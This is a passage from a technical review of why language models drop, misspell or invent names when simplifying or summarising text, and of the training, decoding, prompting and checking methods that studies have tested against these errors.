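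Newer models seem much better at restating facts that conflict with what they know. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine recent open-weight models to write sentences from facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. The researchers also made counterfactual versions of the facts, by swapping entities for others of the same type, and fictional versions with invented entities. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average score was only 0.049 lower for counterfactual input and 0.030 lower for fictional input than for the true facts.

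Even that small difference may come from the judge. Kimi's scores were higher than human annotators' by 0.35 points on true facts but by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones, a gap several times larger than the effect being measured. A less accurate judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, which on its own would have made prior knowledge look like a much bigger problem.

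When a counterfactual source dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Meta's Llama 4 Scout still wrote the true year, 1620. The two largest models added or substituted a wrong entity in less than 1% of outputs, and the smallest models in 2% to 5%. The local subjects may make the test too easy in one respect, because a model can't override a source with a fact it doesn't know. Even the best model correctly classified only 54% of the inputs as true, counterfactual or fictional.

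How much a conflicting passage affects a model also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models on passages that agreed or conflicted with what they had learned in training. Conflict had little effect when a model had to copy a sentence from the passage. When it had to answer a question using only the passage, which often required paraphrase or inference, every model did worse under conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that matched what it had learned.

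Simplification falls between these two tasks, since a model can copy the names but has to rephrase the text around them. Ordinary sources rarely contain implausible passages like those of Sun, Bai and Dredze. The more realistic risk is a source newer than the model's knowledge, such as a report naming a company's new chief executive. For a private person like Clara Whitcombe, the model has no remembered facts to prefer over the source's, although her name could still suggest a nationality.

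### Attention heads that copy names

Each attention layer in a Transformer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights over the earlier tokens. Some heads specialise in copying. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a model has just written "Whit", such a head can find "Whit" in the source and make "combe" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) is an early study of these heads.

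Researchers find attention heads that retrieve facts from a long text by hiding an unrelated sentence in the text and asking a question about it. *DeCoRe* (2024) describes a head's score as the share of the hidden answer's tokens that the head copies. A head that copies seven of an answer's ten tokens scores 0.7. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that these heads affect tasks requiring precise recall more than other heads do, and links their activity to whether a model stays faithful to its input.

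Copying a word and copying its meaning can involve different attention heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) disables each type of head in four models as they process vocabulary lists. Disabling the heads that copy exact tokens could leave a model's ability to produce synonyms unaffected. In OLMo 2, however, disabling the heads that copy meaning also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens. The lists don't test people's names, but a model that retained only the meaning of a name might refer to the right person in the wrong words.

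In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this with names. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B short prompts that each contained one of 100 famous names, then asked it to repeat the name. They blocked attention to the name from chosen layers or tokens, rather than disabling particular heads.

The model could recover the name when only a group of layers in the second half of the network could read it, but never when only a group in the first half could. Blocking these later groups caused most of the failures. The most important of the 36 layers were around the 20th and near the end.

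In another test, information from the name could reach the final position but not the other words in the prompt. Almost half of the answers used different words for the right person, such as "George" for "Orwell". For two of the five prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or none. For example, it answered "Mouse" when asked which of an apple, a mouse, Nobel and a flute was a person.

In those two prompts, attention from the final position to the name was also much weaker. When He and colleagues restored it to its earlier level, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers tested the suspected cause by changing it.

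However, He and colleagues created the fault themselves, so the experiment shows how copying can fail but not whether it fails this way in ordinary use. They also tested only one model, using famous names of one or two tokens, and did not ask it to rewrite text. An unfamiliar surname might be copied less accurately, because the model would have no knowledge of the person to draw on.

Attributing a lost or replaced name to a single attention head requires particular caution. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which heads that favoured the source and heads that favoured memory could swap roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly. Neurons also matter, and *MemoReason* (2026) cites research by Tighidet and colleagues on neurons that suppress copying from the source.

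### Telling the causes apart

A developer can investigate several of these causes without access to the model's internals. Repeating a rewrite at temperature 0 tests the effect of random sampling. Replacing "Clara Whitcombe" with "Anna Smith" throughout the source tests whether the name itself is difficult for the model. Either change may alter the output by chance, so the developer should repeat each test on many sentences.

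Removing the source can show where an unsupported name came from. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) compares a summariser's predictions with the ones it makes without the article, and with those of a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned. If the untuned model predicts the same word without the article but the summariser doesn't, the word probably comes from pretraining. If only the summariser predicts it without the article, it more likely comes from the fine-tuning data. A common name may be easy to guess even when the model copied it, so this test is most useful for names that the source lacks.

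The signs below can overlap, and one error may have several causes.

| Possible cause | Sign that would point to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encoding | The name goes missing under every decoding rule, and strengthening its encoding restores it | Moderate correlations in BART and T5 writing from data, but no test of cause |
| Decoding rule | The right name was the most probable choice, and greedy decoding restores it | A direct comparison in BART, which found a limited effect |
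| Rare or split name | The error disappears when a common name replaces the rare one throughout the source | Indirect, and mostly from translation |
| Prior knowledge | Changing only the name changes a detail that the source states | Strong in older summarisers, but a very small effect in newer models writing from data |
| Failed copying | Attention to the name drops before the error, and restoring it corrects the output | Strong in one model repeating famous names, but untested in rewriting |
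| Noisy references | The fine-tuned model predicts the name without the source, but the untuned model doesn't | Strong for invented names in summarisation, weaker for simplification |

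## Training and decoding methods that keep names

A developer who can train a model, or change how it chooses tokens, can protect names in ways that a prompt can't. The developer can make the system hide names during rewriting, copy them whole, or list them before writing, and can also penalise wrong names in training or restrict the choice of tokens. Most of these methods target one error and can make another more common. For example, a model trained never to invent a name can meet that goal by leaving out every name.

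### Placeholders

A model can't misspell a name that it never sees. A placeholder system therefore works in three steps:

1. NER finds the names in the source, and a program replaces each with a tag such as PERSON1 and stores the pair.
2. The model rewrites the tagged text.
3. The program replaces each tag in the output with the stored name.

Srivatsa, Gokani and Shrivastava (2021), in *SimpleNER Sentence Simplification System for GEM 2021*, trained a Transformer on WikiLarge in this way, using 18 types of tag. Tagging raised SARI from 36.7 to 39.4 on ASSET and from 37.8 to 39.0 on TurkCorpus. They did not count names, and SARI is a poor measure of whether the output keeps them.

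Their evidence on names consists of a few examples. Given a sentence about the birth of Alanna Marie Orton in 2008, the model without tags wrote "Dorothy Marie Orton" and 2007. The full system kept the right name and date but wrote that her parents "supported" her that day. Given a sentence calling Aracaju the capital of a state, the model without tags replaced the name with "it", while the full system kept the name but called the city the capital of the country. In both examples, the tags preserved the name, but the output was still false.

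The model can also write a tag that has no stored name. One output describes yogurt as made by fermentation of "product@1". A program can easily find these failures by searching for leftover tags and listing the source tags missing from the output.

Replacing names with tags also removes information that the model may need. From a tag alone, it can't determine whether to call a person "he" or "she", or explain where a river is. Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that names in specialised texts may need explanation. In their example, the racing driver Sergio Pérez gets one tag for his full name and another for his nickname, so the model has little evidence that both refer to the same man.

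Restoring names in the wrong order is a more serious failure. In this invented example, the tags have types but no numbers, and the program restores names in the order they appear in the source.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Clara Whitcombe replaced Pieter Hoeksma at Norvane Shipping. |
| Tagged source | PERSON replaced PERSON at COMPANY. |
| Model's output | PERSON has left COMPANY. PERSON now has the job. |
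| Restored output | Clara Whitcombe has left Norvane Shipping. Pieter Hoeksma now has the job. |

The model rewrote the text correctly, but restoring the names reversed the facts. As with Anna Lee and Paul Ortiz, counting names won't reveal the error. With numbered tags, the model could write "PERSON2 has left COMPANY1. PERSON1 now has the job," which restores correctly. It may still confuse the numbers, especially if the training program numbers the source and the reference separately. The first person in every reference would then be PERSON1, and the model would learn to begin with that tag regardless of whom it stood for in the source. Each name should therefore have the same number in both texts.

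Maheshwari, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Factually Consistent Question Generation*, compared several kinds of replacement when fine-tuning PEGASUS to write a question that a given paragraph answers. Their most successful version changes only the training references. If a reference question contains a name that the paragraph lacks, a program replaces the name with a rare word, so "How can the U.S. tax system be reformed?" becomes "How can the aster tax system be reformed?" This method is closer to cleaning the references than to hiding names.

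Maheshwari and colleagues report that wrong names fell from 42.8% to 0.67% when they combined rare words with choosing the best of five questions. But the first figure is a share of the questions that contain a name, while the second appears to be a share of all questions. For example, on a test set of 884 questions, only 48 of which contained a name, they report a rate of 0.1131% for the combined method, which is one question in 884.

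The table converts their main results to counts out of 10,000 questions on that basis. A wrong name here is one that doesn't appear in the paragraph.

| Training references and sources | Any name, one question written | Wrong name, one question written | Any name, best of five | Wrong name, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,668 | 1,142 | 2,305 | 516 |
| Numbered tags | 1,818 | 644 | 1,482 | 232 |
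| Numbered tags with types | 2,177 | 766 | 1,691 | 302 |
| Numbered tags, with unsupported names changed to a random source tag | 2,107 | 377 | 1,726 | 145 |
| Rare words for unsupported names | 1,943 | 197 | 1,843 | 67 |

Using rare words alone removed 83% of the wrong names, and choosing among five questions alone removed 55%. Ordinary numbered tags were less effective and also led the model to use fewer names. The number of questions whose names all appeared in the paragraph fell from 1,526 to 1,174 with these tags, but rose to 1,746 with rare words.

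The random source tags show that a bad method can still get a good count. In one training example, the tag that replaced "U.S." stood for 55,000, so the restored question would be about how to reform "the 55,000 tax system". The software would count this as supported. The rare-word figures could miss a similar fault, since NER may not recognise "aster" as a name if the model writes it. Also, leaving out a name is often fine in a question but usually not in a simplified news story.

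### Copying whole names

See and colleagues' early summariser could copy words from the source, but it had to copy a name one word at a time. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, let the model choose a whole name in one step:

1. NER lists the names in the source, and the system averages the encoder's numbers for the tokens in each name.
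2. At each step, the decoder gives a raw score to every vocabulary token and every listed name.
3. A small classifier computes a number q between 0 and 1, which is high when the model should copy.
4. The system weights the two sets of scores and converts them to probabilities.

probabilities = softmax([(1 − q) · v, q · u])

Here v holds the scores for vocabulary tokens and u holds the scores for names. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model selects "Clara Whitcombe", it writes the full name and can't make a mistake partway through. But it can still select the wrong person from the source or spell out an unsupported name from ordinary tokens.

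Xiao and Carenini added SpanCopy to PEGASUS and fine-tuned it on four summarisation datasets. The figures are percentages, first for ordinary PEGASUS and then for SpanCopy.

| Summaries of | Entity precision | Entity recall against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 89.9 → 91.9 | 46.9 → 43.2 |
| News (XSum) | 41.2 → 41.9 | 41.1 → 39.9 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 67.0 → 68.9 | 22.1 → 23.5 |
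| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 52.7 → 56.9 | 21.0 → 20.7 |

The paper gives the average gain in precision as 2.28 points in its introduction and 2.13 in its results section, while the scores in its table give an average gain of 2.2. ROUGE hardly changed, but recall on CNN/DailyMail fell by almost four points, so the model left out more of the names that the editors had chosen.

SpanCopy's gain on XSum was small, probably because many training references contained names the model couldn't copy. By Xiao and Carenini's strict count, most names in XSum's references had no match in the source. When they trained and tested on only the fifth of XSum whose references contained only source names, SpanCopy raised precision from 77.3% to 84.3%. Copying seems to work best after a developer has cleaned the references.

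SpanCopy may also transfer badly to new kinds of text. When Maheshwari and colleagues trained it to write questions, it reduced wrong names from 1,142 to 630 in 10,000 on test data similar to its training data. On Natural Questions, a dataset it had not trained on, wrong names rose from 1,681 to 2,502 in 5,000, and ROUGE-L fell from 25.8 to 11.0.

### Choosing the names before writing

A model can lose a name because it never identifies the name as important. Nan and colleagues tried two ways to train BART to make that choice, both on top of filtered references. The first adds a classifier to the encoder. For each source token, it predicts whether the token begins, continues or lies outside a name that the reference uses. Training minimises

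total loss = summary loss + a · classifier loss

where a is between 0.1 and 0.5. In the second method, the decoder writes the chosen names, then a marker, then the summary. For the General Motors sentence, it would first write "Mary Barra, General Motors" and could attend to that list as it wrote the rest.

On XSum, adding the classifier left entity precision at 98.2%, the same as with filtering alone. Writing the names first raised it to 99.0%. Recall against the reference was about the same, at 79.6% with filtering alone and 80.0% with the names written first, so the model didn't gain precision by avoiding names. ROUGE-L fell from 36.9 to 35.5, which Nan and colleagues attribute to the more complicated output. The model also has to generate more tokens, and it isn't forced to use the names it lists.

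Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature*, use named entity recognition (NER) to extract a list of medical terms from the source article. An encoder processes the list separately, and the decoder attends to both the list and the article. The terms are mostly diseases and chemicals, not proper names.

They tested five models, including BART and T5. The table gives percentages for three of the models, comparing ordinary training and input with training and testing that used the list. LED, an encoder-decoder for long texts, can process a whole paper.

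| Model | Entity precision | Entity recall against the source | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 58.6 → 62.4 | 5.6 → 7.3 | 31.5 → 31.3 |
| PEGASUS | 33.8 → 48.4 | 7.4 → 8.4 | 26.9 → 30.2 |
| LED | 59.4 → 63.7 | 6.7 → 8.5 | 32.9 → 32.2 |

Precision and recall both rose, which is better evidence than higher precision alone. Recall is low because each summary condenses a long paper. The list also has to be present at test time, because BART trained with the list but tested without it had a recall of 5.4%, slightly below ordinary BART.

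Alambo and colleagues also gave the models facts from medical databases. When the list was present, these facts raised precision for PEGASUS and LED but lowered it slightly for BART. They would suit a system that may add explanations, but they expose a strict simplifier to names that the original text lacks.

### Linking names to the right statements

A list of names doesn't show who did what. *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Shen, Liang and Xuan, 2023) addresses summaries that use a source name in the wrong place. In one article, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights put the death toll at 310,000, while the UN estimated at least 220,000. A fine-tuned model attributed the 310,000 figure to the UN.

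Their method adds a penalty when BART represents an entity as more similar to a sentence about someone else than to a sentence that mentions it:

penalty = max(0, s₂ − s₁ + λm)

Here s₁ is the entity's similarity to its own sentence and s₂ is its similarity to the other sentence. The margin m sets how far apart the two similarities should be, and λ grows from 1 to at most 3 when the model has trouble locating the entity. The printed formula swaps s₁ and s₂, probably by mistake, since that would reward the wrong match. A second penalty links each entity to its pronouns in a similar way, to prevent errors such as "his daughter" for "her daughter".

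In a human evaluation of 100 summaries per dataset, misused entities fell from 17 to 7 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23 to 12 on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, however, misspellings rose from 2 to 5 and wrong numbers from 1 to 5. Using only the sentence penalty gave the lowest total on that dataset, 24 errors, against 31 for both penalties and 36 for ordinary BART. These counts are small, but they are direct evidence about entity misuse, which entity precision misses.

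### Rewards and preference training

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a reference, while reinforcement learning scores versions the model writes itself. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a simplifier based on GPT-2 without reference simplifications. The model writes eight versions of each paragraph, and training raises the probability of versions with an above-average reward and lowers the probability of the rest.

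Laban and colleagues use a reward that multiplies scores for simplicity, fluency and salience by the results of two pass-or-fail rules. One rule gives zero if NER finds a name in the output that it didn't find in the source, which makes the whole reward zero however good the rest of the text is. They accept that human editors can safely replace La Paz with Bolivia, but they found that new names from text generators were mostly wrong.

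This rule can't be the whole reward, because the model can lose reward by including a name but not by leaving one out. Suppose the source has three names that readers need, and the model has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. The table gives the average reward for keeping different numbers of names, first with the rule alone and then multiplied by the share of needed names that the output attempts to keep.

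| Names the model tries to keep | Rule alone | Rule × share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the rule alone, "An engineer has a new job" earns the highest reward. The second column favours keeping all three names. That column should count only names that readers need, because rewarding the model for keeping every name would teach it to copy the source.

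Laban and colleagues counter deletion with a salience score and a length limit. To measure salience, a program blanks out about 40% of the original's words, and a second model tries to fill them in using the simplification. The length limit rejects any text shorter than 60% or longer than 150% of the original. When they trained a version without the salience score, its text about NASA's Curiosity rover no longer named Mars and used only "the red planet", a phrase many adults would understand but a young reader might not.

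These safeguards weren't enough on other texts. Keep It Simple did worst in Agrawal and Carpuat's reader study, where it cut the paragraphs almost in half. The length rule applies only in training, so it couldn't prevent these cuts. The ban on new names may have contributed to them, and so may the rewards for simplicity. Laban and colleagues didn't test the system without the ban or count lost and invented names, and they acknowledge that it still produces false statements.

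Preference training is a simpler alternative that needs pairs of good and bad outputs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies a chosen text w and a rejected text l for the same source. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l))])

P is the probability that the model being trained gives a text, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen text becomes more probable and the rejected text less probable, both relative to the frozen copy.

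Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made rejected summaries by replacing the names in good summaries with false ones, then rewriting sentences to add unsupported information. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and used GPT-4o to measure the share of statements that the source supported.

| Parameters | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
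| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helped the smallest models most and gave no visible advantage over ordinary fine-tuning for models with three billion parameters or more. Changing only the names in the rejected summaries didn't help. The smallest model scored 0.71 with those summaries, 0.77 when they also contained a small amount of unsupported information, and 0.71 when they contained a lot. Lakara and colleagues think that if the rejected text differs too much in style, the model learns style instead of faithfulness.

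They also found that very short summaries tend to score as faithful, so they averaged faithfulness with a score for completeness. DPO raised the smallest model's combined score from 0.62 to 0.65. Their preference pairs do not directly train the model to keep names. A developer of a simplifier could add rejected texts that omit a needed name or swap two people's roles, with the rest of the wording unchanged.

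### Forcing or forbidding words

Decoding methods change how the system chooses tokens without changing the trained model. Lexically constrained decoding forces chosen words into the output, using a form of beam search that tracks which required words each partial text contains. Mao, Ren and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries in *Constrained Abstractive Summarization*. According to *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), their system first generates an ordinary summary, then generates a new one that can't end until it includes important entities and noun phrases missing from the first.

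Mao and colleagues report better ROUGE scores and factual consistency on two datasets. Requiring one word or phrase supplied by a person raised ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of adjacent words, by up to 13.8 points. Because a person told the system what to include, that gain doesn't measure how often the system loses names when it runs automatically.

The constraint guarantees that the name appears, but not that the sentence about it is true. A system forced to mention Norvane Shipping might wrongly call it Whitcombe's former employer. Constraints can also cause grammatical errors in languages such as Finnish, where "Helsinki" may need a different ending. The developer also has to decide which names to require, or the simplifier will keep all of them.

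*Edit-Constrained Decoding for Sentence Simplification* (2024) tests constrained decoding for simplification, using the constraints to replace difficult words with easier ones. The method clearly beat earlier constrained systems when its constraints came from human references, which wouldn't be available in actual use. The experiment didn't concern names.

Decoding can also forbid words. King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, studied BART summaries of XSum articles about football transfers. In a sample of 43 references, every one gave the player's full name, even where the article might have only a surname. BART duly turned Brian Graham into "Scott Graham". Their system, PINOCCHIO, works as follows:

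1. It takes the most probable next tokens and applies eight checks to each.
2. It allows a token that passes any check, for example because the model is confident, the model is attending to similar words in the source, or the word is very common.
3. If no token passes, it removes the last token and tries another path.
4. After too many such retreats, it produces no summary.

Human raters judged 42% of PINOCCHIO's XSum summaries fully consistent with the source, compared with 29% for BART. Fluency fell slightly, from 4.79 to 4.65 out of 5. But PINOCCHIO produced summaries for only 8,345 of the 11,333 test articles, and the raters saw only those, so part of the gain may come from skipping hard cases. A simplifier can't leave a gap in a document, but it could keep the original sentence. The confidence check can also miss wrong names that the model generates with high confidence.

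### Context-aware decoding

When a model writes a familiar name in place of the one in the source, the system can reduce the influence of what the model would have written anyway. In context-aware decoding, the model computes its next-token scores twice, once with the source and once without it. Both runs include the instruction and the output so far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, combine the scores like this:

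new score(w) = (1 + α) · score(w with source) − α · score(w without source)

Softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities. In terms of the original probabilities, each token's new weight is

P(w with source) × [P(w with source) / P(w without source)]^α

At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and higher values of α give more weight to the source. Cao and colleagues used a similar comparison to judge whether an added name was true.

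Suppose a model gives Antwerp a probability of 0.45 with the source and 0.30 without it, and gives Rotterdam 0.40 with the source and 0.05 without it. Greedy decoding picks Antwerp. If α is 0.5, the weight for Antwerp is 0.45 × √1.5 ≈ 0.55 and the weight for Rotterdam is 0.40 × √8 ≈ 1.13, so the weighted method picks Rotterdam.

Shi and colleagues tested names directly in question answering, using passages in which the name that answers the question had been replaced with a random one. The model was supposed to give the new name. With α at 1, LLaMA-30B did so for 37.7% of questions, up from 9.6% with greedy decoding. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a version of the method meant to prevent drops in accuracy.

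Summarisation tests have used general faithfulness scores, not counts of names. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, retested context-aware decoding on eight models with α set to 0.3. Scores from FactKB, a faithfulness classifier, rose for all eight models on XSum and for six on CNN/DailyMail. The XSum score for Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters rose only from 54.8 to 54.9. The method's second computation also slowed generation from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token on one graphics card.

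A chat model needs a suitable prompt for the run without the source. *PrefixNLI* (2025) keeps the instruction to summarise and replaces the document with "[Text omitted]". The developer also needs the model's scores for every possible token, which many commercial services don't provide.

Context-aware decoding could also keep difficult words that a simplification should replace. If the source uses "facilitates" and a simple version would use "helps", conditioning on the source probably raises the probability of "facilitates" more than that of "helps", so the method would favour the harder word. A developer should therefore measure readability as well as name accuracy, and could try applying the adjustment only where the model is about to write a name.

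### What each method trades away

The studies above tested only three of these methods on simplification: placeholders, the reward rule and constrained decoding. None of those tests counted lost and invented names. The entries on possible harm combine measured results with likely effects inferred from how the methods work.

| Method | Error it targets | Error it may increase | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
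| Placeholders | Distortion, substitution | Swapped roles, leftover tags, missing explanations | Simplification, question generation |
| Span copying | Distortion, hallucination | Disappearance, wrong choice among source names | Summarisation, question generation |
| Listing names first | Hallucination | Errors carried over from a bad list | Summarisation |
| Linking names to sentences | Correct names in false statements | Misspellings and wrong numbers | Summarisation |
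| Reward for no new names | Hallucination | Disappearance | Simplification |
| Preference training | Whatever the rejected texts contain | Disappearance, if they contain only additions and swaps | Summarisation |
| Required words | Disappearance | Correct names in false statements | Summarisation; simplification, but not with names |
| Forbidden words | Hallucination | Missing outputs | Summarisation |
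| Context-aware decoding | Substitution from prior knowledge | Harder wording | Question answering, summarisation |

Required words and placeholders can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, because requiring a placeholder can make sure that it appears, while the placeholder protects the name's spelling. A developer could tag the names in a source, require the tags for the names readers need, and reject any tag that the source doesn't contain. This would control which names appear and how the output spells them, but a check on the statements would still have to confirm that Whitcombe replaced Hoeksma and not the reverse.

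## Prompting, checking and repairing outputs

Developers who use a finished model through a commercial service usually can't retrain it or change how it chooses tokens. They can still control what they put into the model and what they do with its output. The following procedure needs nothing else:

1. List the names in the source and mark the ones that readers need.
2. Give the model the source, the list and instructions for using the names.
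3. Generate several candidates.
4. Check each candidate for unsupported names and for missing names, then check its statements about those names.
5. Choose the best candidate, repair any small fault, and check the result again.
6. Send anything that still fails to a person.

Placeholders also fit this procedure, because a program swaps the names outside the model.

### Instructions about names

Prompts for rewriting often include an instruction to keep every name and add none. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, 2026) used such prompts to build OpAI-Bench, a dataset for testing software that detects AI-edited text. They had GPT-5.4 and other models polish, paraphrase, restyle, compress and expand human-written sentences. The prompts for all five operations include the line "Preserve all names, numbers, dates, locations, and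 other entities exactly" and forbid new named entities.

Including this line in a prompt doesn't show that it works. Bsharat and colleagues discarded rewrites that broke the required format, for example by splitting a sentence in two, but they don't report how many of the remaining rewrites lost or gained a name. Their length limits may make the instruction harder to follow. A compressed sentence must have 60% to 80% of the original word count, which may be impossible without dropping a name if the sentence consists mostly of names. An expanded sentence must be at least 20% longer without any new facts, and a model may invent something to reach that length.

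*Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested a similar instruction, to preserve the author's voice, by measuring how 13 features of style changed when three models rewrote personal narratives. The average change was 1.11 standard deviations when the prompt asked for an improved text, 1.16 when it asked only for a rewrite, and 0.76 when it asked the model to preserve the author's voice. Even with that instruction, 85% of the features still moved in the same direction. An instruction about names may work better, since a model can copy a name exactly but has to guess what makes up an author's voice.

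A developer can test the instruction by running the same few hundred sources with and without it, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. People should then count the lost and invented names in both sets of outputs. They should also compare how easy the texts are to read, because a model could keep more names by changing less of the text.

A simplification prompt can list the names that must appear, the names that the model may leave out, and any explanation that someone has already confirmed. This is more precise than "preserve all names", which is the wrong request for simplification because it keeps names that readers don't need, and a ban on new names rules out useful explanations. Whether a list works better than the general instruction still needs testing, but later checks can compare the output with it.

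### Choosing among candidates

A model may get a name wrong in one attempt and right in the next, so generating several versions gives the developer a choice. Akani and colleagues tested this on news summaries by BART. They produced 77 summaries of each article using beam search and several kinds of random sampling, then chose one in three steps:

1. Compute the share of names and quantities in each summary that are absent from the article, allowing for variant forms.
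2. Keep the summaries with the lowest share.
3. From these, take the one to which BART gave the highest probability.

The table compares this method with ordinary beam search and two other ways of choosing from the candidates. The percentages are the share of summaries with at least one absent name or quantity.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, absent name | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | XSum, absent name | XSum, ROUGE-1 |
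|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 3.86% | 43.74 | 52.48% | 45.32 |
| Highest probability | 20.57% | 41.99 | 61.24% | 40.26 |
| Best entailment score | 12.92% | 43.61 | 54.98% | 40.92 |
| Lowest share of absent names, then highest probability | 0.035% | 42.19 | 21.49% | 40.16 |

On XSum, the method scores five ROUGE-1 points lower than beam search. Choosing by probability alone lowers the score almost as much, so the name filter accounts for only 0.1 points. Entailment scores were a poor way to avoid names absent from the source, which supports checking names separately.

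The fall in absent names is partly automatic, because Akani and colleagues used the same measure to choose summaries and to evaluate them. They also had two people check the summaries of ten XSum articles. One annotator initially found no difference between the methods, but after the two discussed and settled their disagreements, they judged 62% of the names correctly used with the new method and 49% with beam search.

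Even with 77 candidates to choose from, a fifth of the chosen XSum summaries contained a name absent from the article. If each candidate had an independent 50% chance of failure, 77 failures in a row would practically never happen. The model must therefore be adding absent names nearly every time for some articles, and generating more candidates would probably help little with those.

The method also does not count omissions, so a summary without any names can rank above one that names everyone correctly except one minor figure. For simplification, the developer should also count the needed names missing from each candidate.

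Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, trained a checker to assess whether an article supports the dates, amounts and other quantities in its summaries, and used it to choose among them. They avoided people's names, partly because texts often replace them with pronouns. For training data, they labelled human-written XSum summaries as correct and made false copies by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the article. This trains the checker to detect quantities that are used in the wrong place, as well as those missing from the article. The labels were unreliable, however, because many XSum summaries contain quantities that are not in the article.

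Using this checker to choose among BART's candidate summaries raised ROUGE-1 precision from 41.5 to 43.5 and lowered recall from 49.6 to 47.9, so F1 rose only from 44.6 to 44.8. Choosing the shortest candidate raised F1 to 45.4, but those summaries contained an average of 0.69 quantities, compared with 0.92 for the checker's choices. A developer who judged the methods by ROUGE alone would have preferred the one that left out more quantities.

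Three volunteers also compared the original summaries with the checker's choices. They all agreed in 19 cases, preferring the checker's choice in 12 and the original in seven, a split that could easily be due to chance. One article was about the death of a three-year-old girl. The original summary gave her age correctly, but the checker selected one that said she was six.

The simplifier in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* chooses among five candidates without checking names. It scores each candidate on the share of source words kept (weight 0.40), suitable length (0.25), shorter words (0.20) and words common in plain-language medical summaries (0.15). The best run used Claude Sonnet 4 and had the highest SARI of the sentence-level entries, at 47.43. The paper gives no result for a single candidate, so the contribution of the selection step is unknown.

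A wrong city would barely change this score. Suppose two ten-word versions of the sentence about Clara Whitcombe's job differ only in whether they say Rotterdam or Antwerp. The Antwerp version loses 0.04 because one of the ten source words is missing, then regains a little because Antwerp is a shorter word. If it were also slightly easier to read in some other way, it could score higher than the Rotterdam version. Names therefore work better as a condition that a candidate has to meet before the developer compares readability.

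### Repairing a faulty output

When no candidate passes, a program or a second model can try to correct the best one. According to Akani and colleagues, Chen and colleagues replaced names in a summary with names from the article and then chose among the resulting versions. This removes invented names, but counting invented names can't show whether a replacement is correct, because every replacement comes from the article.

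Marturi and Elwazzan used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, for the repair in their entry to the 2025 SimpleText task. They gave it the source and a simplified text, and told it to remove unsupported or contradictory content and to return the text unchanged if it had no errors. They tried this on the output of two simplifiers, one of which followed a plan. The table shows the scores before and after repair.

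| Texts | Simplifier | SARI | US school grade needed | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 217 plain-language summaries | With plan | 42.98 → 33.41 | 7.8 → 13.0 | 0.48 → 0.96 |
| 217 plain-language summaries | Without plan | 42.92 → 42.06 | 9.9 → 12.8 | 0.49 → 0.62 |
| 37 Cochrane abstracts | With plan | 42.33 → 37.33 | 7.8 → 12.9 | 0.48 → 0.91 |
| 37 Cochrane abstracts | Without plan | 40.32 → 41.25 | 9.6 → 12.7 | 0.59 → 0.76 |

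The repair undid much of the simplification. With the plan-guided system, it doubled the length of the summaries and raised their reading level by five school grades. The prompt probably contributed, because it lacked instructions to keep the text simple or to change only the faulty words.

Marturi and Elwazzan conclude that the repaired texts are more faithful, but their evidence is higher BLEU and greater similarity in wording, which can both rise when a model copies more of the source. They didn't count the errors that the repair removed or introduced, in names or elsewhere.

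Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, tried a much more cautious repair. Their system works as follows:

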